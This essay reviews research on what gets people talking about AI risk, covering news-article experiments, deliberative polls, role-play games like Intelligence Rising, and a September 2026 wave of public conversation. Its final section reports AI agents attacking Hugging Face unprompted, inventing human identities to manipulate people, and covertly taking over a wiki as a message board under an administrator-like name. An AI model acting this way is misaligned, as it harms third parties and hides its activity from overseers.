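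Roniger also measured only the intention to talk, and in the 47 experiments that compared intentions with behaviour, behaviour changed about half as much. If the articles raised intentions by 0.2 standard deviations, a typical small effect, actual talk might rise by 0.1. By Lehr's formula, a researcher would need 1,600 people in each group to detect that, and Roniger had about 300.

### Articles about benefits and articles about risks

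Another experiment, in May 2024, compared the effects of good and bad news about AI on 3,165 Americans, matched to the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some then read a 426-word mock news article about how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. Others read a 405-word article about the dangers of AI in the same areas, for instance that pupils might never learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers. Because each article combined several subjects, the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one.

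The favourable article raised people's expectations of AI's effects on daily life by 0.40 points on a scale from 1 to 7, while the critical one lowered them by 0.80. The critical article also reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points and increased support for federal regulation by 0.21, while the favourable article left views on regulation unchanged. The critical article's effects are large for a single short text, and it described ordinary harms in schools, hospitals and workplaces.

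An earlier experiment used one sentence for each side. The negative sentence said AI could "spell the end of humanity", and support for AI development was 55% among people who read it, compared with 58% among people who read neither. A bare mention of extinction seems to have little effect, although the negative sentence also mentioned other dangers. Details may matter more than the size of the threat.

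The researchers may have enlarged the effects by removing anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. This excluded the least patient people from the article groups but not from the control group, which had no article to read. The researchers also asked nothing about conversation, so the study doesn't show whether reading 405 words about schools and hospitals would lead people to talk to a teacher or a nurse.

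The critical article also changed readers' view of science. They were less inclined to think that science can overcome almost any problem and more inclined to think that it creates new ones, by 0.22 points. They agreed more strongly that scientists should understand all the problems AI might cause before releasing more of it. Readers who feel this way have a complaint that is easy to voice and that most listeners will recognise. But if a friend asks for evidence, they will find it harder to cite the scientists who signed the extinction statement, because some of those scientists built the technology that the article made them distrust.

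## Do organised discussions change how people talk about AI?

Someone who worries about AI in schools can ask an expert at a public meeting how common the problem is and hear another person challenge the answer, which isn't possible when reading a newspaper. Organised discussions range from a book talk with audience questions to a weekend in which strangers debate policy in small groups.

People at organised discussions can ask about whatever confuses them and get a reply. They may also hear someone admit to a doubt they thought was theirs alone. Hearing this in person corrects a mistaken belief about other people's opinions more directly than a published poll does. They also practise putting their view to someone who may disagree. Practice seems to help, since students who had spent 90 minutes discussing climate change or racism expected less discomfort the next time.

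Research on other subjects suggests which remarks change minds in a group. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) cites one study in which statements backed by reasons changed opinions more, and another, of 65 people in eight groups, in which personal experiences had a significant effect. Groups don't necessarily push their members to extremes. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion Rather than Polarization* (2021) examines town hall meetings about the US budget, where organisers had randomly assigned nearly 3,000 people to tables. The researchers compared similar people seated with different neighbours and concluded that people at the tables were persuading one another.

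But an organised discussion removes the hardest step in everyday talk, which is raising the subject. The organiser has already done that, so nobody has to wonder whether mentioning AI will spoil the evening. People who talk freely there may still say nothing about AI at home.

### An evening at Harvard

About 180 people came to the Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may be better placed than earlier kinds of AI to understand what people value.

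Attendees answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event, and 89 answered both times. The main question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

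Participants chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each range as its midpoint. The median's 20-point rise, from "40–60%" to "60–80%", was therefore the smallest the form allowed. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 left them unchanged.

Newcomers to the subject moved most.

| How much people said they had already heard about the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
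|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

None of the ten self-described experts became more worried, and two became less worried. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to weigh the objections, but two people are too few to show a trend. The survey also asked about prior knowledge only after the event. People who were surprised by the talk may therefore have rated their prior knowledge lower, which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they were.

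The study had no control group, and people may have felt that they ought to sound more worried after hearing Soares explain why they should be. Half of the attendees are missing from the results, perhaps including some who left early because they disagreed. Soares also co-wrote the study, so he had an interest in the result.

The audience was far from typical. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 people already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

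Kestin and Soares measured concern and support for making the risk a priority, but not whether people meant to talk about it. They also asked how confident people were in their estimates, on a scale from 1 to 5. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02, and it rose by 0.80 among people who had heard only a little about the argument. This could make conversation easier, because many people stay quiet when they doubt their own competence. But people can become more confident in an estimate without being able to defend it. Perhaps ten people spoke in the 13 minutes of questions, and the other 170 got no practice.

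### Giving everyone a turn

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they learn about a subject and discuss it in small groups. James Fishkin of Stanford University developed the method. An advisory committee first checks the briefing materials for balance. Participants then read arguments for and against each proposal, discuss them, and agree on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Researchers usually also survey a control group that does not take part.

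Stanford uses a program to run the video discussions in its online polls. It manages the queue of speakers, prompts people who haven't spoken, steps in if someone is rude and moves the group through the agenda. Family conversations rarely have anyone who does all this. People who distrust AI may also be reluctant to join a discussion that software moderates, which could keep some of the most worried people away.

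People in online discussions seem to benefit from seeing one another. Demos, a British think tank, tried audio-only rooms in an online discussion of social care in the London borough of Camden. A member of the team writes in *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* that hiding people's faces didn't seem to be what encouraged them to speak. Several participants would have preferred to see the others, and starting with cameras on helped people get to know one another.

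### Norwegians discuss parole

Discussion made Norwegians more favourable to AI in public services. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) describes a deliberative poll on the possible use of AI to decide where refugees should settle, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to release on parole.

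The supplement to *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024) describes how the two events, held in June and September 2022, were run. Each group discussed the subject and voted on which two questions to put to the experts. A moderator then asked the most popular questions from all the groups. This should suit people who stay quiet for fear of looking ignorant, because the experts hear each question as coming from the group.

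The researchers compared 118 participants with a control group of 89 people. On a scale from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), participants' support for using AI to settle refugees rose from 4.28 to 5.22, while the control group's rose from 4.19 to 4.26. Participants' support for using it in parole decisions rose from 3.58 to 4.49, and for sick-leave meetings from 4.32 to 5.17, while the control group's support again hardly changed. These effects are large, at around two-thirds of a standard deviation.

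Participants also felt better informed. Their ratings of their own knowledge of AI improved by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.01 in the control group. The articles that Brodeur and colleagues tested left readers feeling less informed. An article can show readers how much they don't know, while a group with experts on hand can also help them learn. If people keep quiet because they doubt their competence, feeling better informed may matter more for everyday talk than the change in support.

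Participants may have warmed to AI because they learned how officials make these decisions now. Someone who had never thought about how refugees are assigned to towns may find an algorithm less alarming once they know what it would replace. The Research Council of Norway paid for the project, so a technology company's influence can't explain the result. *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, the project's page at NORCE, the research centre that hosted it, also reports that participants still had significant concerns, which differed by political party and social background.

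Even so, the participants were unusual. The researchers randomly selected 24,001 Norwegians and recruited 207 of them, fewer than 1%. Of those recruits, 61% had higher education, compared with 36% of people who didn't take part. Both events also took place before the release of ChatGPT, when most Norwegians had little experience of AI.

### A weekend on chatbots in four countries

In October 2023, Meta worked with Stanford on a much larger online poll about how AI chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and on 1,108 people in control groups who only filled in the surveys. Participants spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals, such as whether a chatbot should have to tell people that it isn't human.

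| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought AI had a positive impact, before | 77.6% | 56.4% | 65.8% | 49.8% |
| Thought AI had a positive impact, after | 81.7% | 61.0% | 74.6% | 54.4% |
| Had used a chatbot, before | 62.0% | 61.7% | 64.2% | 59.5% |
| Had used a chatbot, after | 74.3% | 69.0% | 73.6% | 71.3% |
| Knew what a chatbot "hallucination" is, before | 25.3% | 39.5% | 29.1% | 34.0% |
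| Knew what a chatbot "hallucination" is, after | 32.7% | 60.0% | 45.5% | 49.6% |

Favourable views rose in all four countries, by four to nine points. Chang and colleagues compare participants with the control groups only on the proposals, so some of the rise might have happened anyway. But few people in 2023 would have learned what an AI hallucination is between two surveys without help. People might need the word in a conversation about AI, and half of the Americans still got it wrong after a weekend of explanation.

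Participants became more positive about chatbots in some ways and more critical in others. In Spain and the United States, the share who agreed that chatbots repeat biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points. Agreement that chatbots would cost students their ability to think critically fell in every country, by up to 7.1 points in Brazil. Compared with the control groups, participants in all four countries turned against letting a chatbot use past conversations without telling the user, but became more favourable if the user knew and could delete the history. Learning to attach conditions like these is useful in a conversation with someone who thinks AI is either wonderful or terrible.

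Some of these changes may be due to chance, particularly in the United States. Chang and colleagues compared about 36 proposals in each country, and only four American results differed significantly from the control group. At the usual 5% threshold, about two would do so by chance alone.

Participants in every country rated the value of the small-group discussions above 8 out of 10. This was the closest any of these polls came to measuring the quality of the conversations. But a person can find a discussion valuable because it was well run and still feel uneasy about having one without a moderator.

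### What the later polls put on the agenda

Stanford has since held several more polls on AI. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes one held in October 2025 with 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado. They discussed Colorado's law on AI systems that help make decisions about people, for example in workplaces, health care and housing. The national control group had 273 members and the Colorado one had 67.

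The national groups were big enough to be informative, but the Colorado groups were small. By Lehr's formula, a comparison of final answers in Colorado could reliably detect only a gap of about 26 percentage points or more, such as 37% against 63%. Asking the same people before and after makes smaller changes easier to detect, but a modest change could still easily be missed.

Other polls have had AI companies as partners. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum in November 2025 with 503 people in the United States and India, involving Meta, Microsoft, PayPal and three other firms. Participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to these uses if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. The lab's *AI Wearables* describes two more forums run with Meta, in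 which 300 Americans and 250 Indians discussed devices such as AI glasses.

These agendas all concern how to use a product or regulate a decision. Participants could ask for an approval button on an AI agent, but the organisers hadn't asked them whether anyone should build more powerful systems. A deliberative poll on loss of control over AI would have to brief people on a subject where experts disagree about the basic facts. The method allows for this, because participants hear from experts who disagree, but the results on chatbots don't show which way opinions would shift.

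### Easier discussion need not mean more worry

People with little prior knowledge changed their views most at Harvard, and they became more worried. In the four-country poll, people who had been unfamiliar with AI also seem to have changed their views a lot, but they became more favourable towards it, according to Alice Siu of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab in its *Navigating the Future of AI*. This second pattern is uncertain, because Arnesen, Tai and Serban call the differences between social groups unclear in *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, and set out to measure them with the same data.

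The two groups moved in opposite directions, most likely because they were discussing different things. Harvard's audience heard an author argue that AI could kill everyone, and then heard objections. Meta's participants spent a weekend discussing what chatbots should be allowed to do, and many tried one. Each group moved towards the view that its agenda made easiest to imagine. Organisers therefore have some influence over the outcome of a discussion even when the briefing is balanced.

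Some supporters of public discussion hope it will calm people. Rose (2026), who works on AI at IBM, argues in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that involving the public in decisions about AI would "ease anxiety, and boost adoption". Campaigners who think the anxiety is justified would have little reason to welcome that. But it is a mistake to judge a discussion by how worried people are afterwards, whether the hope is for less worry or more. Someone can go home less afraid and still find AI risk easier to discuss, because they now know what a hallucination is and can explain when they would trust a chatbot.

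However, calmer people may want to discuss AI risk less often. In the surveys by Orr and colleagues, worry predicted how often people talked about global warming, so a reassuring event could leave participants better able to talk about AI but with less reason to. Researchers could find out which effect is stronger by contacting participants a month later.

### What happens after everyone goes home?

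None of the AI events described here seems to have included a later survey on whether participants had raised the subject with anyone. The best evidence comes from politics. *Expanding the Conversation*, by Lazer, Sokhey and colleagues, reports a field experiment in which randomly selected constituents joined an online session with their US senator. The researchers also collected data on people the participants knew. Participants discussed the session's topics with others much more as a result of attending. The effect didn't depend on who the participants were or what kind of people they talked to.

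The session with the senator led people to talk more, which the online course on climate conversations did not measurably do. The course taught people skills, but the session gave them news to share. Someone might tell colleagues the next day, "I was in a meeting with our senator", but few people announce that they have completed some training. An AI event might need a similar attraction, such as a well-known scientist who answers questions, though people might then talk about the scientist rather than AI.

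Organised discussion can also affect what people do long afterwards. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, studied an event where more than 500 randomly selected US voters discussed five national issues. About a year later, participants differed from a control group in how they intended to vote and how they actually voted. The researchers attribute this to greater political engagement, which probably involves more conversation. The effect may not extend to raising AI with a friend, though, because voting is private and takes place on a fixed day, while people have to choose when to start a conversation.

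The four-country poll on chatbots could have answered this question with little extra work. It already had control groups and a second survey, which covered behaviour and found that more people had used a chatbot. The second survey could have gone out a few weeks later with one more item, on whether people had discussed AI with family or friends. By Lehr's formula, the combined sample from the four countries could have detected a rise from 20% to 25% in the share who had.

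Such a poll still wouldn't show whether discussion itself changed people's minds. Participants in Norway and in the four-country poll also read briefing materials and heard experts, which may have influenced them more than the discussion did. To test this, organisers could give a third group the same materials and recorded expert sessions to study alone.

### How many people can a discussion reach?

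Organised discussions take a lot of effort for the number of people they involve. To find 1,545 participants for the chatbot poll, the polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people. About a third were interested, and 39% of those the organisers then invited turned up. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly of 40 citizens in French-speaking Switzerland. A recent European Union panel on democracy, whose topics included AI, involved around 150 people, about one for every three million residents. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that more than 500 local events supplemented the panel.

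Demos has budgeted €1 million for its trial, which covers Camden and South Staffordshire. More than 1,200 Camden residents answered an opening question about social care, and 41 of them went on to discuss it over three online sessions. If South Staffordshire draws similar numbers, the project will cost about €400 for each person who answers the question, or about €12,000 for each person who joins the discussions. Part of the money pays for developing methods that later projects can reuse, so the next trial should be cheaper.

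Online meetings also save on travel and hotels. But *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cautions that the evidence that moderated discussion makes opinions less polarised comes from face-to-face events, so online ones may not work as well.

The number of participants understates an event's reach if each of them tells other people. If the Harvard talk led 30% of its 180 attendees to have a conversation about AI risk that they wouldn't otherwise have had, that would make 54 conversations. The SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored, with its 1.8 million views, would match that if it prompted one viewer in 33,000 to talk. No affordable experiment could detect such a small effect, so a video could prompt more conversations than a public meeting without anyone being able to prove it.

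A library talk costs far less than a deliberative poll because it needs only a room, a speaker and someone willing to ask awkward questions. It also draws people who live near one another, so anyone who sees a neighbour there knows of someone nearby who is willing to talk about AI.

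## Do games and role-play get people talking about AI risk?

Most people at a public talk only listen, but in a game everybody has to say something, because play stops until each player has made a move. Serious games are meant mainly for learning or changing behaviour. A common kind is the tabletop exercise, in which people play the decision-makers in an imagined crisis and talk through what they would do. Armies have taught strategy with war games since the late 18th century.

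The best-documented game or role-play about AI is Intelligence Rising. Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge had the idea after visiting Oxford in 2017. During the visit, Avin took part in a three-person role-play about the future of AI that "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*.

### Four hours of Intelligence Rising

A session usually has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours. The players divide into four teams, which run the US and Chinese governments and one technology company from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent. The briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, allow ten minutes for the teams to get into character and choose their first moves. A game has four to six rounds, each of which lasts about half an hour and represents two years.

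Every team has a budget, military power, cyber power for hacking others and defending itself, and "soft" power, such as influence over public opinion. In each round, a team takes two actions, at least one of them in public, and decides what its AI researchers will work on. Teams also bargain with one another. For instance, a company might sign a treaty to hold back its most advanced research, then continue it in secret. The facilitator rolls dice to decide which actions succeed (a five or six is a success) and tells the players how the world has changed.

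Things usually get worse during the game, as new AI products put people out of work or spread propaganda. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan may also cut off the supply of chips. The facilitator keeps a score for global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10 and can drop to 2 or 3 by the fourth round. Everyone loses if the score reaches zero, or if a team builds a "transformative" AI system without enough safety measures. A transformative system is one that could change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team wins by building such a system safely, or by getting far enough ahead in money or in one kind of power.

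Afterwards the facilitator reveals what the teams did in secret. Players then judge how well they served their character's goals, say what surprised them and point out any of the facilitator's decisions they disagree with (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020, *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*).

### Who played, and what the facilitators saw

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Three facilitators each listed the lessons they had learned, then worked together to sort them into groups. They had filled in a report form after only 17 of the games, so much of the evidence comes from memory.

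The players were far from a cross-section of the public. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very interested in AI risk. Half of the other 38 were for university courses, training courses or student groups. In at least 25 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

Players usually worried about privacy, disinformation and bias early in a game, and about catastrophe later. In almost every game, at least one team championed safety. But no team that was about to launch a transformative system held it back because of safety concerns, although the facilitator nearly always offered that choice.

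Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that playing the game made drastic change from AI seem a normal thing to discuss. They think this let players talk openly about matters that might sound too speculative or controversial at work. But they call this an impression, and they designed and ran the game themselves. They had no control group, and they planned to report surveys and interviews with players separately. The impression also concerns conversation at the sessions, where most players already had a professional reason to discuss AI and so probably needed less help raising the subject than other people would.

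### Speaking in character

Playing a role might make talking easier because players can voice an opinion without presenting it as their own. Someone playing a Chinese minister can say that an American company is about to end the world, and if the others laugh, they are laughing at the character. This could help people who stay silent for fear of looking foolish.

Students on a course about the ethics of language technology made a simple game called Debatable. *Practising responsibility* (2025) describes how players argue for positions whatever they believe, then vote on whose argument was most convincing. A worried player could argue for a pause in AI development and afterwards say it was only part of the game. But nobody else could tell whether the player meant it, so people who wrongly think that few others are worried would learn nothing about their friends' real opinions.

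An imaginary situation can also help people speak freely without asking them to play a character. Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024), in *Power and Play*, watched 16 people play the card game *What Could Go Wrong?* for an hour and a half. The players came from three teams at two technology companies and one group of activists, and all had discussed AI ethics with their teammates before. They matched a technology, such as automated food delivery, with a kind of user or an event, such as a blind customer or a plague of locusts, and discussed what might happen. Fifteen players then gave interviews.

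A card that read "random crashes" led one player to tell his teammates that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. He had never told them this before, although they often discussed safety. Another player said that nothing they discussed in the game would affect their pay the next month. Others found it easier to criticise an imaginary product than a colleague's project.

This openness didn't seem to carry over to real work. One participant had seen earlier training exercises go well until people discussed their own projects and became defensive. Widder and colleagues doubt that games lead directly to safer products, but think they can help people find allies. For example, one researcher had talked about AI replacing workers with only some colleagues, because she assumed the rest weren't interested. Hearing them speculate during the game showed her how easy it was to misjudge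 them. Geiger and Swim's students had misjudged one another in a similar way. But the study had 16 players and no follow-up, so it can't show how often this happens or whether the new allies kept talking.

### Taking turns

The best evidence on whether games prompt conversation outside the session comes from Hello, a game about dying. Groups of four to six people answer questions from a booklet, such as what three non-medical facts their doctor should know about them. Everyone writes an answer, then reads it out or passes. Players can give one another chips for thoughtful comments, and a coin toss decides whether the person with the most or the fewest chips wins. They play as themselves, so Hello tests the value of taking turns, and of being allowed to pass, without the cover that a role provides.

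*Association of Participation in an End-of-Life Conversation Game With Advance Care Planning* (Van Scoy, Levi and colleagues, 2020) reports on people who played the game at churches, health centres and other community venues across the United States. The 380 participants had an average age of 62, and most were African American. The researchers telephoned them three to eleven months later and interviewed 220. Of these, 176 (80%) said they had since talked to loved ones about end-of-life issues, and 70% had discussed the game itself.

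This result reflects actual conversations, months later. Even if none of the 160 people who weren't interviewed had talked to anyone, the share who had would still be 46%. But there was no control group, and many people in their sixties discuss such matters anyway. More than a quarter of the participants had made life-or-death medical decisions for someone else in the previous five years.

*Using the consolidated framework for implementation research to evaluate a model* describes a randomised trial designed to address this problem. Some communities play Hello, some receive a presentation and a discussion guide, and some play Table Topics, a conversation game about other things. The third group is included because an evening with friendly strangers might make people more talkative about any subject. The main outcome, however, is whether people complete a legal document about their medical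 care within six months.

### The conversation afterwards

A debrief after a game gives players a subject they all know about and a reason to discuss it. They can argue about why a treaty collapsed in the game without first explaining what AI is. In the role-play World Climate, players negotiate as United Nations delegates, and a computer model calculates how much the planet would warm under their agreement. The first round of pledges always falls short, which prompts questions, and the session ends with a group conversation.

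Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, surveyed people before and after 39 role-play sessions with 2,042 participants in eight countries. They combined four intentions into one score, which rose by 0.28 standard deviations. Two of the four were to discuss climate change, one with family and friends and the other with peers. People who came to feel more urgency also tended to have stronger intentions, while those who learned more facts did not.

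The rise was small, and it was in people's intentions, which they reported within minutes or days of playing. Only 42% of participants gave usable answers, and there was no comparison group that didn't play. Because every session included a debrief, the study also can't show whether the debrief made any difference. Its main advantage over the AI games is that the players weren't all enthusiasts, since in 16 of the 39 sessions people had to take part for a course or programme that wasn't about climate change.

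### Games for people who don't run countries

Most tabletop exercises on AI are for people with power. *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that a centre at RAND, the American research organisation, has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played Cabinet members in a crisis caused by AI.

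There have been several attempts to reach other people. CSER lists five versions of Intelligence Rising, including a board game and a role-play for large groups. One player wrote their own version for 8 to 20 people, *AGI development role-playing game*, but it still assumes some knowledge of AI. Revealing the secret moves is also optional, so a host who is short of time could easily skip it, although it may give players the most to talk about.

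The Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences has run a "megagame" about AI ethics, in which many teams with conflicting goals play at once. The university said in a blog post that players might feel uncomfortable at times, but that roles had helped them understand opposing views. It planned to interview the players later.

*Ethical playgrounds* (Mehnert, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) presents a game from the European project TechEthos. Members of the public form a "Citizen World Council" that guides four technologies, including the language processing behind chatbots, and say what excites and worries them about each one. This is closer to a conversation at home than pretending to be the president, because the game centers on the players' own opinions.

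A small group that met in India in 2025 built a free online exercise to make such games less exclusive. The player handles a misinformation crisis during an election, while an AI program tells the story and plays the other characters. This removes the cost of a facilitator, but it also removes the other people, so players don't find out that a neighbour is worried too. An online game may still teach people something worth telling others. Ofcom (2025), the British communications regulator, tested an online game about romance fraud on 4,201 adults, comparing it with text guidance and unrelated information, and found strong evidence that it worked as an educational tool. The trial did not measure whether players went on to warn their friends.

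### What the rules assume

A game's rules reflect its designers' opinions, and players may not notice this. The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, so that players would conclude that progress might be quicker than they had thought. The designers were later surprised to find that the faster pace was more accurate. They also wrote the rules so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early. Facilitators observed that companies outpaced governments in most games, but this result comes partly from the rules. Players who tell friends about it as something they learned about the world are partly repeating the designers' opinions.

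World Climate has assumptions too, but researchers can check its model against temperatures since 1850. Transformative AI has no such record, so the outcome of an AI game depends on dice and the facilitator's judgement. Players also don't get the balanced briefing that people receive in a deliberative poll.

Who can win also matters. In *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a designer considers giving every faction its own goals, with everyone else losing if the AI achieves its goals. The alternative is to set no goals and see what happens, which the designer thinks is more scientific but less satisfying. Under the first rules, players know from the start that the AI is an opponent.

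Roles can mislead in a similar way. Players of Intelligence Rising, who were mostly from Europe and the United States, were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones, and Americans had trouble switching between a Democratic and a Republican president. The game has no team for ordinary citizens. Its designers tried adding less powerful players in early versions but found that they had little effect on the outcome. A player could come away able to explain an AI race but convinced that people like them can't do anything about it.

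Some of these biases could be useful in conversation if the facilitator admits them. Avin and colleagues say they point out the fast pace of progress in every debrief. A sceptic who thinks the game is rigged can then discuss AI risk by saying how they think events would really go.

### Back at home

A game's mood may also stay with players afterwards. *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour* reports an experiment in Britain that compared an interactive story about the climate with an unrelated game. The climate story led more players to imagine their future selves (72.4% against 49%), but also made players sadder, more anxious and more helpless. After medical students played a card game about climate and health, *Drawing a line from CO2 emissions to health* found more worry but no sign of immediate action in the following weeks. People who keep quiet to spare their families "doom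 and gloom" might have more reason to do so after such a game.

Effects on behaviour can also fade. *Exploring the role and mechanisms of environmental serious games*, a review, describes a game that cut players' electricity use during the study, but the savings had disappeared a year later. That study had 82 participants, and several others in the review had fewer than 50.

No published study seems to have asked players of an AI game, weeks later, whether they had raised the subject with anyone. A study comparing an AI game with an unrelated one would need about 300 people in each group to detect a rise from 20% to 30% in the share who had done so, by Lehr's formula. At ten players a session, that means at least 30 sessions of each game. Intelligence Rising took nearly four years to reach 43 sessions. A shorter game that needs no trained facilitator would be much easier to test.

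It may also help to play with the people one wants to talk to. A pilot study, *Facilitating Advance Care Planning Conversations Among Patients With Cancer*, tested the game Hello with patients and their caregivers and found it acceptable to both. The person each player needed to talk to was already at the table, so they didn't have to raise the subject later at home. A family could play a similar game about AI, using a booklet of questions such as which decisions they would never want a machine to make for them. Anyone could pass on a question they found too gloomy.

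## Why did AI risk become dinner-table talk in September 2026?

In the second week of September 2026, many Americans began asking one another whether AI could kill everyone. Nobody had to organise these conversations. The immediate cause was a series of posts on X by Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who was little known outside the AI industry.

### From the summer's break-ins to the resignation

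The news had been alarming for weeks. OpenAI had disclosed that its experimental models attacked Hugging Face without a human telling them to. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had made a disclosure of its own, and Fortune (2026) describes the stir the two companies caused.

Moody describes two further incidents in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026). During tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, AI agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they solved tasks together, making some edits under a name that looked identical to an administrator's. The public learned of the wiki takeover only days before Coxon resigned, although OpenAI seems to have known for months.

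Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. On the evening of September 8, he announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter, the Wall Street Journal had published its own story 18 minutes earlier.

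Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how to keep AI systems doing what people intend, replied 83 minutes after Coxon's first post. He agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* also reports that Hubinger called the risk from present models low and said he feared future systems that improve themselves. Coxon drew the same distinction on CNN. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him as saying that "right now there's no risk of extinction".

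### Who talked, and to whom

A Wall Street Journal report, republished by the Hindustan Times, collected examples of the conversations that followed. Two parents approached Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey congressman, at his daughter's field hockey game and asked what was going on. Several people at a Bible study in Miami asked their minister about AI. A software executive's parents, both in their eighties, asked him about security. In Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'*, the writer's mother texted her to ask why "that researcher" would say such a thing.

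In all of these cases, someone asked a person they expected to know more, and asking about the day's biggest news story does not make anyone look incompetent.

Making an argument was riskier. Patrece Lucas, a mental health counsellor in Detroit, sent her group chats a link to Coxon's CNN interview to support her view that people trust AI too much. Only "a small subset" of her friends agreed. Others, she told the Journal, "think I'm the weird friend". The subject was on television every night that week, so heavy coverage doesn't remove the risk of seeming strange.

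Parents had their own reasons to talk. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation concerned with AI and jobs, read the warnings just after taking her children to school. "I immediately reacted to it as a mother," she told CNN, and she cleared her schedule to write about her fears on X (Shammas 2026, *Parents confront a new fear*). According to *Майките срещу AI*, Vesti.bg's Bulgarian version of the CNN report, other parents went to online forums for support or shared articles in group chats while they tried to work out whether the danger was exaggerated. The founder of Mothers Against Media Addiction was less alarmed about extinction and wanted to focus on the harm technology already does to children.

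One mother from North Carolina travelled to Washington with the campaign group PauseAI US. She talked to congressional staff about extinction, held up a photograph of her 16-year-old daughter, and ended every meeting in tears. But she asked CNN not to name her, because she works as a therapist and didn't want her fears to affect her patients.

For these parents, children and extinction were a single subject, because a parent who asks whether their daughter will live to grow up is asking about both. Trippenbach and colleagues had treated the two as competing themes in their test of 18 messages, and the messages about children did far better than those about extinction.

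Reporters look for people who are talking, so these stories can't show how common such conversations were. The Journal also reported that an executive coach spoke to about a dozen chief executives at a Bay Area event that Thursday, and none took seriously the idea that AI could threaten humanity. The Indian Express editorial *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* argued that most people, after decades of living with nuclear weapons and rising seas, would wonder what the fuss was about.

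### What the numbers measured

During the surge, Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI received a record number of page views, more than ten times the usual number. Nate Soares's publisher told him that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had sold more copies on that Wednesday than it usually did in a week. Both figures show that people were curious, but not that they discussed AI risk with each other.

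The following week, Politico published a poll by Public First, a polling company that had questioned 2,064 US adults online between September 13 and 15. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, including 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Donald Trump. Asked what should happen next, 48% wanted a pause in development and 31% wanted it to continue.

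"Eventually" sets no deadline, so someone who thinks AI will outlast humanity by the year 3000 could honestly have answered "almost certain". Talking Points Memo, a political news site, also warns against treating majority opinion on this subject as a guide to the facts.

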